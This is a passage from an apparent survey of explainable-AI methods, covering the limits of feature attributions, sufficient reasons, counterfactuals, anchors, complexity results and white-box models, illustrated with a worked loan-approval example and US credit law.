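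The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough for their outputs to vary freely away from the input, as is true of moderately sized neural networks. Linear models are not rich enough, and attributions answer such questions about them correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover the loan model, because its features are yes-or-no, but the rival lender example shows directly that the same thing can happen there.

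A worst-case result may not apply to models trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range and checked whether the attributions had indicated the better direction and identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, which measure the slope at the input and don't add up to the prediction, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

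These experiments suggest that the theorem is more than a curiosity, but it is easy to overstate. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the problem is what users try to infer from the result. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore goes too far when it summarises the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds the theorem unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It argues that failures on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features are more worrying.

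Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. They calculate that a user may need about 20,000 runs to find out reliably whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, even assuming that the output can't change faster than the pixels do. The loan applicant needs only three runs, each with one of her problems fixed.

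### One number too few

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) find a conflict between completeness and another property that people expect of a saliency map, an attribution displayed as a heatmap over the input. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the possible inputs into regions and, within each region, computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

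Changing a feature slightly has the same effect everywhere in a region, so it seems reasonable for all inputs in that region to get the same map. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence. Their version of completeness is looser than the axiom above and requires only that some rule can recover the output from the map and the input. But a map can't generally have both properties. With n features, a region's formula contains n weights and a constant, while the map has only n numbers. Two different formulas can therefore share a map, and no rule can recover the outputs of both. This assumes that the map doesn't pack two numbers into one, for example by interleaving their digits, which no practical method does. Adding a baseline helps only in special cases, such as when the baseline lies in the same region as the input or the network has no constants.

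Integrated Gradients is complete, so it does not satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1.5, 1.5) gets attributions of 2.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, so x₂ appears more important. At (2, 2) both attributions are 4, and at (4, 4) they are 10 and 6. All three inputs lie in the region where x₁ matters three times as much as x₂, but the path from the baseline to each input also passes through the other region.

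Full-gradients address this by giving a share of the output to every bias (the constant added inside each unit) as well as to every feature. For a ReLU network, these shares add up exactly to the output without a baseline, and they also satisfy weak dependence. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2 but is flat there, so x gets nothing and the constant at the front gets the full 1.

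Full-gradients describe more of the network's inner workings than ordinary attributions do, but they are harder to use. A rejected applicant would learn little from being told that a constant in the third layer contributed to the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the numbers into a single heatmap, FullGrad, which did well in their tests. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, the output changed least for FullGrad. But FullGrad is a saliency map with one number per pixel, so it can't keep both guarantees.

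### One explanation for every case

An attribution that is right about one applicant can also mislead about the next. In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) imagine a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. The doctor asks what it would recommend without the third result and expects 2 units. The system recommends 3 and attributes 1.5 units to each remaining result.

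They prove that an explanation method can't in general be interpretable, efficient and consistent all at once. Interpretable means its explanations belong to a chosen set of simple functions. Efficient means each explanation gives the model's exact output for the input it explains, which is the completeness axiom. Consistent means the method gives the same explanation for every input. If a method met all three conditions, one simple function would match the model on every input, so the model would itself be that function. For any model outside the chosen set, the method must therefore break at least one condition.

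The result covers removal-based explanations, which test what happens when features are removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 such methods, including SHAP and LIME. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) objects that someone has to specify in advance which functions count as interpretable. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the errors must be.

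In the loan model, if we treat the applicant's attributions as a general rule, scores start at 4 and lose 2 points for a blemished history and 1.5 each for high debt and missing collateral. Among people with a steady income, this rule gives the right score for four of the eight combinations of the other features and is off by 1.5 for the rest. The additive rule that minimises the squared error over all eight has the same deductions but starts at 4.75. It is off by 0.75 for every combination, including the applicant's, which it scores at −0.25 instead of −1. Requiring the attributions to add up to her exact score therefore doubles the largest error for the other combinations, from 0.75 to 1.5.

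Zhang and colleagues would call the second rule truthful, because it captures as much of the model as an additive rule can. They present truthfulness as a partial form of efficiency, in which the explanation is true but not the whole truth. This is close to the distinction between soundness and completeness, although a rule that gets every score slightly wrong is only loosely sound.

### A narrower question

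Defenders of attributions can reply that most of these results fault attributions for not answering a question they were never meant to answer. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as dividing a single prediction among its features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise separates methods that divide up a prediction from methods that construct alternative inputs. The figure of −1.5 for debt is a legitimate answer to how the gap between this applicant and that customer divides up, which is a different question from what the applicant should change.

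The reply is fair, but people do use attributions to answer the second question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted a Shapley value near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's results. The zero for collateral in the table above shows why that inference is unsafe.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Baseline Shapley to financial language, states its baseline, a piece of text, and defends the method by its axioms. Disclosing the baseline would help the loan applicant see that the zero for collateral came from comparing her with someone else who had none, but it would not show her the interaction.

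Some critics would drop the completeness axiom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call it too restrictive when combined with the requirement that unused features receive zero attribution. If a method meets both requirements and is linear, each feature's attribution for a smooth model equals the model's slope with respect to that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further condition on the method, the model's curvature limits the size of that remainder. Methods with very different justifications may therefore share the known faults of simple gradients, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

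They propose building attributions up from very simple functions instead. In one version, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature is fixed and the others vary. For the loan applicant, this gives 2.25 for income, 0.25 for history and 0.5 each for debt and collateral. These add up to 3.5 rather than her score of −1, and they still treat debt and collateral separately, so giving up completeness does not by itself recover the interaction.

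Other recent criticism concerns models that perform equally well but use their features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attributions add up to the prediction. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found the same instability in practice, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from equally trained networks. The maps also showed which parts of the trace were important, but not what about them mattered. A highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in a heartbeat's trace, could mean that its height, shape or timing mattered.

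### Putting the interactions back

Giving numbers to combinations of features as well as to single features can recover the lost information. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Integrated Gradients did not address interactions, and researchers have since developed interaction indices that do. A simple version gives each feature the effect of changing it alone from the baseline, and gives each pair the extra effect that appears only when both change. With the ideal customer as the baseline, history gets −2, debt and collateral get 0 each, and the pair of debt and collateral gets −3.

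These numbers also add up to −5, but now the applicant can use them. Repairing her history would remove 2 points of the loss, while repairing either debt or collateral would remove the 3 points assigned to the pair. The zero for debt therefore does not mean that her debt is harmless. The rival lender's model would give −1.5 to debt, −1.5 to collateral and nothing to the pair, so she could also tell the two lenders apart.

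A simpler option is to treat debt and collateral as one group, similar to the grouped attributions that *Sum-of-Parts* recommends. History then gets −2 and the group gets −3, so the explanation correctly gives the group the largest share and uses two numbers instead of three. But the rival's model would get the same grouped numbers, so the applicant still would not know whether one repair is enough.

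Zhang and colleagues also add terms for combinations of features. In experiments on film reviews and photographs, their methods reduced the error of the explanations by a factor of up to 31.8 compared with alternatives. For the loan model, one term for debt and collateral removes the error completely. If the lender also chose a baseline customer who differed from the applicant in all four features, anyone with the baseline's score and the three non-zero terms could work out the scores of all 16 kinds of applicant, so the explanation would be equivalent to the lender's secret formula.

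Models with more features need many more terms. Four features form only six pairs, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a network may also depend on larger groups. Even for single features, exact Shapley values are hard to compute in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes, because they average over every possible set of features. A lender whose model uses 100 features would have to choose a few interactions to report, and an applicant could not tell whether the list included the one that decided her case.

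## What can one or a few features tell us?

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants a plain reason, not a list of numbers. The lender could give her several reasons based on the loan model. It could say that her payment history counted most, because that feature has the largest negative attribution against the ideal customer. It could say that her high debt and lack of collateral made the refusal certain. Or it could say that either less debt or some collateral would have gotten her the loan. All three statements are true of the model, but the first would lead her to work on her payment history, which would not have changed the decision.

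Listing the top few features helps only a little. Debt and collateral tie for second place, so a list of two would drop one of them arbitrarily, while a list of three would include everything except her steady income. She couldn't tell from either list which changes are worth making.

### What was enough for a refusal

A sufficient reason is a set of a person's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were removed. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) build a theory of explanation on this idea in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*.

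For the refused applicant, high debt and no collateral together form a sufficient reason, because nobody with both can score more than 1. Neither is enough by itself, since an applicant with only one of them gets the loan if she has a steady income. High debt, no collateral and a blemished history would also guarantee a refusal, but they aren't a sufficient reason because the history is unnecessary.

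The applicant's high debt and lack of collateral guarantee a refusal, and every other set of her values that guarantees one contains this pair. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason, like this one. They also define statements of the form "even if ... because ...", and one of these would correct the impression that the attribution gives. The model would have refused the applicant even if her payment history had been clean, because she has high debt and no collateral.

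Some decisions have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose an applicant has the same problems and also lacks a steady income. Her debt and lack of collateral again force a refusal, but so do her income and history, since the score can't rise above 0 when I = 0 and H = 0. If the lender gave her only one of these reasons, it would be telling the truth, but she could fix everything it mentioned and still not get the loan. Darwiche and Hirth therefore define the complete reason for a decision as all of its sufficient reasons joined by "or". They also note that a decision can have very many sufficient reasons, so a complete reason can be long.

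### What would have reversed it

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, which describe the smallest change that would have led to the outcome the person wanted. These explanations can be given "without opening the black box", in the words of their paper's title, because people can learn what to change without learning how the model works. The EU's highest court later suggested a similar approach in CK's case.

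The refused applicant has two one-feature counterfactuals, having less debt and having some collateral. Any larger set of changes that would have gotten her the loan includes at least one of these, because the model refuses her whenever she has high debt and no collateral. In general, a set of changes can reverse a decision only if it alters at least one feature in every sufficient reason for that decision. The applicant without a steady income was refused for two sufficient reasons, and she needs at least two changes to address both.

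| Question | Applicant with a steady income | Applicant without one |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature has the largest negative attribution against the ideal customer? | Payment history | Income and payment history, tied |
| What was enough for the refusal? | High debt and no collateral | High debt and no collateral, or no steady income and a blemished history |
| What is the smallest change that would have reversed it? | Less debt, or collateral | A steady income or a clean history, plus less debt or collateral |

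Each entry fully answers its own question but is a poor answer to the others. For example, the sufficient reason "high debt and no collateral" appears in both columns, although the two applicants need to do different things.

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals also hold under different conditions. The applicant's sufficient reason holds whatever happens to her income and history, but a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. If she pays down her debt but loses her job in the meantime, her score will be 0 and the lender will refuse her again, even though the counterfactual was true when she received it.

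Someone also has to decide what counts as the smallest change. Counting the changes is natural when features are yes-or-no, but a real lender would have to judge whether paying off $5,000 is a smaller change than pledging a car.

### Rules that almost always hold

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that hardly ever occur. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) relaxes this requirement from certainty to high probability. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, and other inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a model that classifies reviews by tone almost always returns "positive" for sentences containing the words "not" and "bad".

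An anchor's precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for an altered version of the input that still satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95 percent and prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach it.

If all 16 combinations in the loan model are equally likely, "high debt and no collateral" has a precision of 100 percent and a coverage of 25 percent. "High debt" alone has a precision of 62.5 percent, so it doesn't qualify as an anchor. But if only 4 percent of applicants have collateral, and the other features are evenly split and independent, "high debt" has a precision of 97 percent. It also becomes the preferred anchor, because its coverage is 50 percent and the pair's is 48 percent. The explanation then needs only one feature,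 but the applicant no longer learns about collateral, her other way to get the loan.

For most models, nobody can calculate precision exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues start with an empty rule, run the model on altered inputs to estimate which added condition gives the highest precision, add it, and repeat until the rule very probably meets the threshold. An anchor may therefore fail in up to 5 percent of cases, and there is a small chance that it fails more often.

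When they applied this method to a model that predicts whether loans on the website Lending Club will go bad, one anchor had a single condition, a FICO score of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the loan amount mattered too. FICO, a widely used American credit score, is a single feature that summarizes many details of a person's borrowing, so someone who learns that her score was too low will want to know why.

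Short rules can also expose facts about a model that its owner might prefer to hide. One anchor for a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

The method does not guarantee with certainty that an anchor is sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked anchors for 100 images from each of three collections, using software that can prove facts about neural networks. At most a quarter of the anchors in any collection were provably sufficient, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 3 percent. The test was not especially harsh, because the remaining pixels could change only within a limited range.

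The result of such a test depends heavily on what happens to the features outside the rule. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) tested anchors for images of handwritten digits in several ways. 98 percent of the anchors held up when they searched for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the prediction, but only 16 percent did when they set all those pixels to zero. Sufficiency tests therefore have a baseline problem similar to the one that affects attributions.

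### How hard short reasons are to find

The loan model's four features form only 15 non-empty sets, so a person can check them all. But the number of sets doubles with every added feature, and Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) show in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that there is probably no general shortcut. For models with d yes-or-no features, they ask whether some set of at most k features fixes the output with at least a given probability, such as 95 percent.

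They prove that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines two difficulties. A computer has to search a vast number of possible sets, and for each set it has to work out how often the output stays the same when the other features vary, which is hard in itself.

Sampling can get around the second difficulty if borderline cases don't matter. But the search remains hard even if the set may be somewhat larger than the smallest one. Listing all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any fixed α between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, that guarantee would be barely better than listing every feature. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, since it would make many apparently hard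 problems easy.

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result and that people routinely solve other problems that are hard in theory. The result rules out a method that works well on every model, but it doesn't show how well methods work on the models people use. Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended the hardness results to neural networks with continuous inputs, including the case where reasons must hold with certainty.

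In practice, researchers usually look for a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, rather than the smallest sufficient set. A program starts with all the features and tries them one at a time, dropping each one it can prove unnecessary. This takes only one proof attempt per feature, but the result depends on the order in which the features are tried. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features are sufficient together and neither can be dropped, although a third feature would have been enough on its own.

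### How long they turn out to be

For neural networks that classify images, the proven sets are large. Boumazouza and colleagues tested two networks that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The sets averaged about 224 pixels for one network and 114 for the other. They guaranteed the prediction only if each remaining pixel changed by no more than 0.05, on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. A guarantee against arbitrary changes would need at least as many pixels.

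In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) studied a larger digit network with about 17 million parameters and allowed changes of up to 0.25. Explanations for three images averaged 457 pixels, more than half the image. They call an explanation of this kind for another image "too large to be meaningful".

Part of this length comes from the software, which has to keep any pixel it can't prove unnecessary within its time limit. In De Palma and colleagues' experiment, the program kept an average of 207 pixels because it found changes that altered the prediction, and about 249 more because it ran out of time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues cut the average size for digits from 409 pixels to 204, within the same 100-second limit, by first testing sets of pixels on a reduced version of the network. The true minimal reasons may be much shorter than the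 published ones, though nobody knows by how much.

Logical formulas can describe more than a list of fixed pixels, but they can also be far longer. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports formulas of tens or even hundreds of megabytes for a single prediction. Some of its experiments use networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer. Such networks would normally fit in a few megabytes, so an explanation of one prediction can probably be larger than the whole model.

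Another approach is to train a network to have short reasons. Bassan, Eliav and Gur gave their networks a second output that marks the features on which the prediction is supposed to rest. During training, they altered the unmarked features, ran the network again, and penalised it if its prediction changed or it had marked too many features.

The resulting explanations were much shorter, containing 1.4 percent of the pixels for handwritten digits, 13 percent for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 percent for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the researchers searched for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the prediction, they found none in 99, 90 and 81 percent of cases respectively. Failing to find such a change is weaker evidence than proving that none exists, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for proven sets. The training also reduced accuracy by about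 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 5 on ImageNet. It does not help someone facing an existing model's decision, which may have no short explanation.

### Who chooses the reason

People may want short explanations because of the kind of question they ask, and not only because they have limited patience. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded that people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened and not another, and expect to hear the one or two causes that matter for that contrast, not everything that contributed.

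A one-feature answer can be complete when the question is why two cases were treated differently. Suppose the refused applicant knows someone with the same income, history and debt who got the loan. The two differ only in collateral, so naming collateral fully answers why the lender treated them differently. If her acquaintance also had no collateral but had little debt, the full answer would be debt. Gilpin and colleagues suggest that a why question has been answered when nobody can keep asking why. By that test, naming collateral is enough if she only wants to understand the difference in treatment, but not if she goes on to ask why collateral helps some applicants and not others.

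The person who asks for an explanation often doesn't choose which cause it mentions. A lender that earns more from secured loans has a motive to mention collateral and leave out debt. One that wants the applicant to stop applying could mention her payment history, which takes years to repair. Neither lender would have to say anything false, so checking each statement for soundness wouldn't catch them.

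An example from Darwiche and Hirth shows how choosing which reason to give can hide discrimination. A college's model admits people who pass the entrance exam and also meet any one of several other conditions, such as high grades or a rich hometown. Susan passes the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. The college could truthfully tell her that her exam result and grades were sufficient. But her exam result and hometown would also have been sufficient, and the model can treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of where they come from. By giving only the more respectable sufficient reason, the college would hide this discrimination, which the complete reason would reveal.

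Researchers can also encourage misleading explanations without meaning to. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that people asked to judge explanations are strongly biased towards simpler ones. Researchers who rely on those judgments may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. For example, most people would find a blemished payment history a convincing reason to refuse this applicant, though it made no difference to the decision.

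### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law restricts what kind of reasons lenders can choose to give for refusing an application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary doesn't require a particular number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Credit scores come with standard reason codes for this purpose, such as one for card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits.

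This is often enough to reveal that the lender has the wrong data, but it is less useful to someone whose data are correct and who wants to know what to do next.

The commentary also lets lenders choose among methods of selecting the reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. Another uses the average among all applicants. These averages serve the same purpose as the baseline in an attribution.

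In the loan model, if all 16 combinations are equally common, the people who score exactly 2 average 1 point for history and have no penalty for debt. Compared with them, the refused applicant is 1 point lower on history and 3 points lower on debt. The lender would therefore put debt first, which is better guidance than the attribution against the ideal customer. But the 3-point penalty depends on both debt and collateral, so the lender still has to decide whether to call it "high debt", "no collateral" or both.

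Under the commentary, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter that listed high debt, lack of collateral and payment history might well comply. It would leave out the points, the cut-off and the fact that improving either her debt or her collateral would have been enough. The rival lender, whose model would have required two improvements, could send her the same letter.

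French law requires more from public bodies that use algorithms to make decisions about individuals. On request, they must disclose the data they used and the parameters they applied to the person's situation, with their weighting where appropriate. If a similar rule covered private loans, the applicant would learn how her points were calculated and would need only the cut-off to check the refusal herself.

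## Is a white-box model a complete explanation of itself?

A loan refusal letter can mislead because it is separate from the model that made the decision. If the lender instead gave applicants the formula it used to decide, the explanation could not disagree with the model or leave out any step of the calculation. For this reason, Nauta and colleagues call white-box models fully reasoning-complete by definition.

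In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use white-box models for important decisions instead of building surrogate models to explain black boxes. Rudin thinks that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the people who receive its explanations can't tell whether their own case is in that 10 percent.

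Even a surrogate that matches nearly all of a model's predictions may use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a surrogate could imitate the model quite well with a rule based on race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be misled into thinking that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, although the model never uses race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

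### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is short enough to give in full. An algorithm called CORELS produced it using records from Broward County, Florida, and it predicts whether the police will arrest someone within two years.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
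3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences doesn't meet the first condition but does meet the second, so the model predicts arrest. At 24, the same person with the same record would reach the last line, which predicts no arrest. Readers can also see that the model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences, which they might object to.

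According to Rudin, this list makes both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS does on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if people filling in the COMPAS survey mistyped 1 percent of the entries, more than half of all surveys would contain an error. Neither model considers how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this about COMPAS, but anyone who reads the rule list can see that it leaves the charge's seriousness out.

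COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that the model would be interpretable if the company published it.

### Every model is identical to itself

The claim that a model explains itself completely doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the model, so it applies to ResNet too.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept this consequence. They apply four standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks and argue that complexity never stops something from being an explanation. For example, if someone explains an event by deducing it from a general law, and then replaces that law with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it, the result is still a deduction, though harder to follow. Erasmus and colleagues therefore consider neural networks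 already explainable, but say that complexity reduces people's understanding. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Any advantage of white-box models must therefore come from people being able to read them, which the type of model doesn't guarantee. As Lipton's comparison showed, a huge linear formula or a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. Lipton also describes decomposability, a kind of transparency that requires every input, parameter and calculation to make sense by itself. A linear model often needs heavily processed features to perform as well as a neural network. So someone who chooses a linear model because it is readable may end up with a simple sum of features that are hard to interpret, while the network works on the original data.

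### Conditions that made no difference

Small models with meaningful features can also be awkward to read. Suppose the lender draws its loan model as a decision tree that tests income, history, debt and collateral in that order. The refused applicant's path is steady income, blemished history, high debt and no collateral. Only the last two matter, because they are a sufficient reason for refusal whatever her income and history.

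Rearranging the tree would help her but create the same problem for someone else. If the tree tested debt and collateral first, her path would contain only those two conditions. But an applicant with little debt, no steady income and a blemished history would then have a path that started with his debt, although his income and history alone guaranteed the refusal. Every tree for this model has this problem. The lender refuses anyone with no steady income and a blemished history, and anyone with high debt and no collateral, so whichever feature the tree tests first will be irrelevant to some refusals.

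Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that this redundancy has no limit. For any number of features, there is a tree in which one person's path tests all of them, although a single feature would have settled the prediction. They also measured redundancy in trees and rule lists trained on public datasets, using a program to remove as many conditions as it could from each explanation. In many datasets, the explanations for some predictions had no unnecessary conditions. But on the worst datasets, the average share of unnecessary conditions reached about 60 percent for trees built with one commercial tool and about 50 percent for rule lists. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, they found a path with 19 conditions, at least 10 of which were unnecessary.

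With rule lists, people can also make the opposite mistake and read too little. The loan model's decisions fit into this list:

1. If debt is high and there is no collateral, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is steady, approve.
3. Otherwise, if history is clean, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Someone approved under the second rule might think that a steady income was enough. The refused applicant also has a steady income, but the first rule applied to her, so the second was never reached. Each "otherwise" depends on the conditions in all the rules above it, and in a long list these are hard to track. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change of features would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every list.

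They conclude that even interpretable models need explaining. Their standard is demanding: they call a model comprehensible only if a person can look at it and find a sufficient reason for its prediction that contains no redundant conditions. A path with redundant conditions is still true, and nothing about the model is hidden. Their program also took only a fraction of a second to shorten each explanation. Redundancy is therefore a weak objection to the completeness of white-box models, though it is a good reason not to give the full path to someone who asks why they were refused.

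### Which features ever matter?

A reader may also want to know which features the model could do without for every applicant, not just one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard it is to find these features with how hard it is to find a short reason for one decision.

Their global version of a sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision for every applicant. For the loan model, this set contains all four features, because each one affects the decision for at least one applicant. The refused applicant's sufficient reason contains only two.

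The smallest sufficient reason for one person's decision is easy to find when the model is linear. The rival lender's formula, 2I + 2H − 1.5D − 1.5(1 − C), can give at most 4 points. The applicant's blemished history rules out 2 of them, her debt 1.5, and her lack of collateral 1.5. Refusal is certain once more than 2 points are ruled out, so her history and debt are enough. In general, a program can rank the features by how far each pushes the score towards the decision, then select them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse it.

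The global question is harder because a feature can have a weight and still never matter. Suppose a scoring sheet gives 10 points for each of three features and 1 point for a fourth, and the lender approves anyone with 15 or more. The fourth feature could change the decision only for someone with exactly 14 points from the other three, but those can only add up to 0, 10, 20 or 30. It therefore never changes a decision, though a reader has to work this out from the weights. With a hundred features and irregular weights, checking whether some combination falls just short of the cut-off is a version of subset sum, a famous hard problem.

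The table gives the results that Bassan, Amir and Katz report for finding the smallest sufficient set.

| Model | For one person's decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the size of the model. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, two applicants who match on the chosen features but get different decisions prove that those features aren't enough. Nobody knows a comparably short proof for every case where they are enough. coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. For a neural network, checking whether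 one given set of features is enough is already coNP-complete.

Trees and networks are easier to explain globally than locally because a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, while a model has only one minimal global set. Dropping unnecessary features one at a time, in any order, therefore leads to that set, and for a tree, checking whether a feature is unnecessary is fast.

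For the global question, a linear model therefore falls into the same complexity class as a neural network. These are worst-case results, so the two aren't necessarily equally hard in practice. If a scoring sheet uses small whole numbers, a computer can list all the possible totals and answer the question quickly. The answer may not be very useful, though. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) points out that the global set often includes nearly all the features, as it does for the loan model. Still, the results show that someone can see every weight of a linear model and be unable to tell whether one of its features does anything.

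### A test that requires every part to have a description

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* gives a test for inherent explainability that is meant to replace the intuition that people know an explainable model when they see one. The test treats a model as a graph in which each node carries out one operation and passes on the result. Anyone who says the model is explainable must annotate pieces of this graph. Each annotation contains a claim about what a piece does and evidence for it, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the piece. The annotations must cover every node and every combination of nodes, up to the whole model.

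The loan model passes easily. It has one annotation for each of the three terms in its formula and a fourth stating that the lender adds the terms and compares the total with the cut-off.

The paper's example is PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 features and three interactions between them. Its explanation has an annotation for each feature, four for groups of features such as demographics and treatments, and one for the whole model. According to the annotation for age, each extra year raises the risk by about 7 to 8 percent. Annotations of single features would not be enough, because PREDICT contains an interaction between age and diabetes, so the effect of age depends on whether a person has diabetes.

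The hard case is a linear regression with 10,000 features. It's easy to annotate each feature with its weight, and one more annotation can state that all 10,000 contributions are added together. These annotations cover every part and every combination, so the regression formally passes. But *Explanation Beyond Intuition* calls the last annotation "explanatorily vacuous" because it only repeats that the model is linear. It fails a separate requirement, that an explanation must be understandable to a particular audience and serve their purpose. If the features fall into meaningful groups, a better explanation may be possible. If they don't, the model probably has no explanation that people can use.

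So coverage alone doesn't let the test separate readable models from merely visible ones. A decision tree with a million leaves would also formally pass, because each path describes itself and exactly one path applies to each person. Dense neural networks, which should fail according to the paper, raise the same difficulty. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections and therefore about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections, with nothing to indicate which sets do something meaningful. But anyone could describe the whole network by annotating each neuron with its weighted sum and stating that the results pass to the next layer. If that description isn't good enough, it is again because it helps nobody.

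The test therefore still relies on the intuition it was supposed to replace, now in the form of a judgement about the audience. It still improves on unsupported claims of explainability, because it requires people to write down their explanation, including how the parts interact, and lets others check it. It also distinguishes a model that is explainable from one that someone has explained.

### Transparency without comprehension

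Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model. People also have to reason correctly about what the model shows, which takes technical skill and knowledge of the subject. A model that is clear to its engineers may therefore mean little to the people affected by its decisions.

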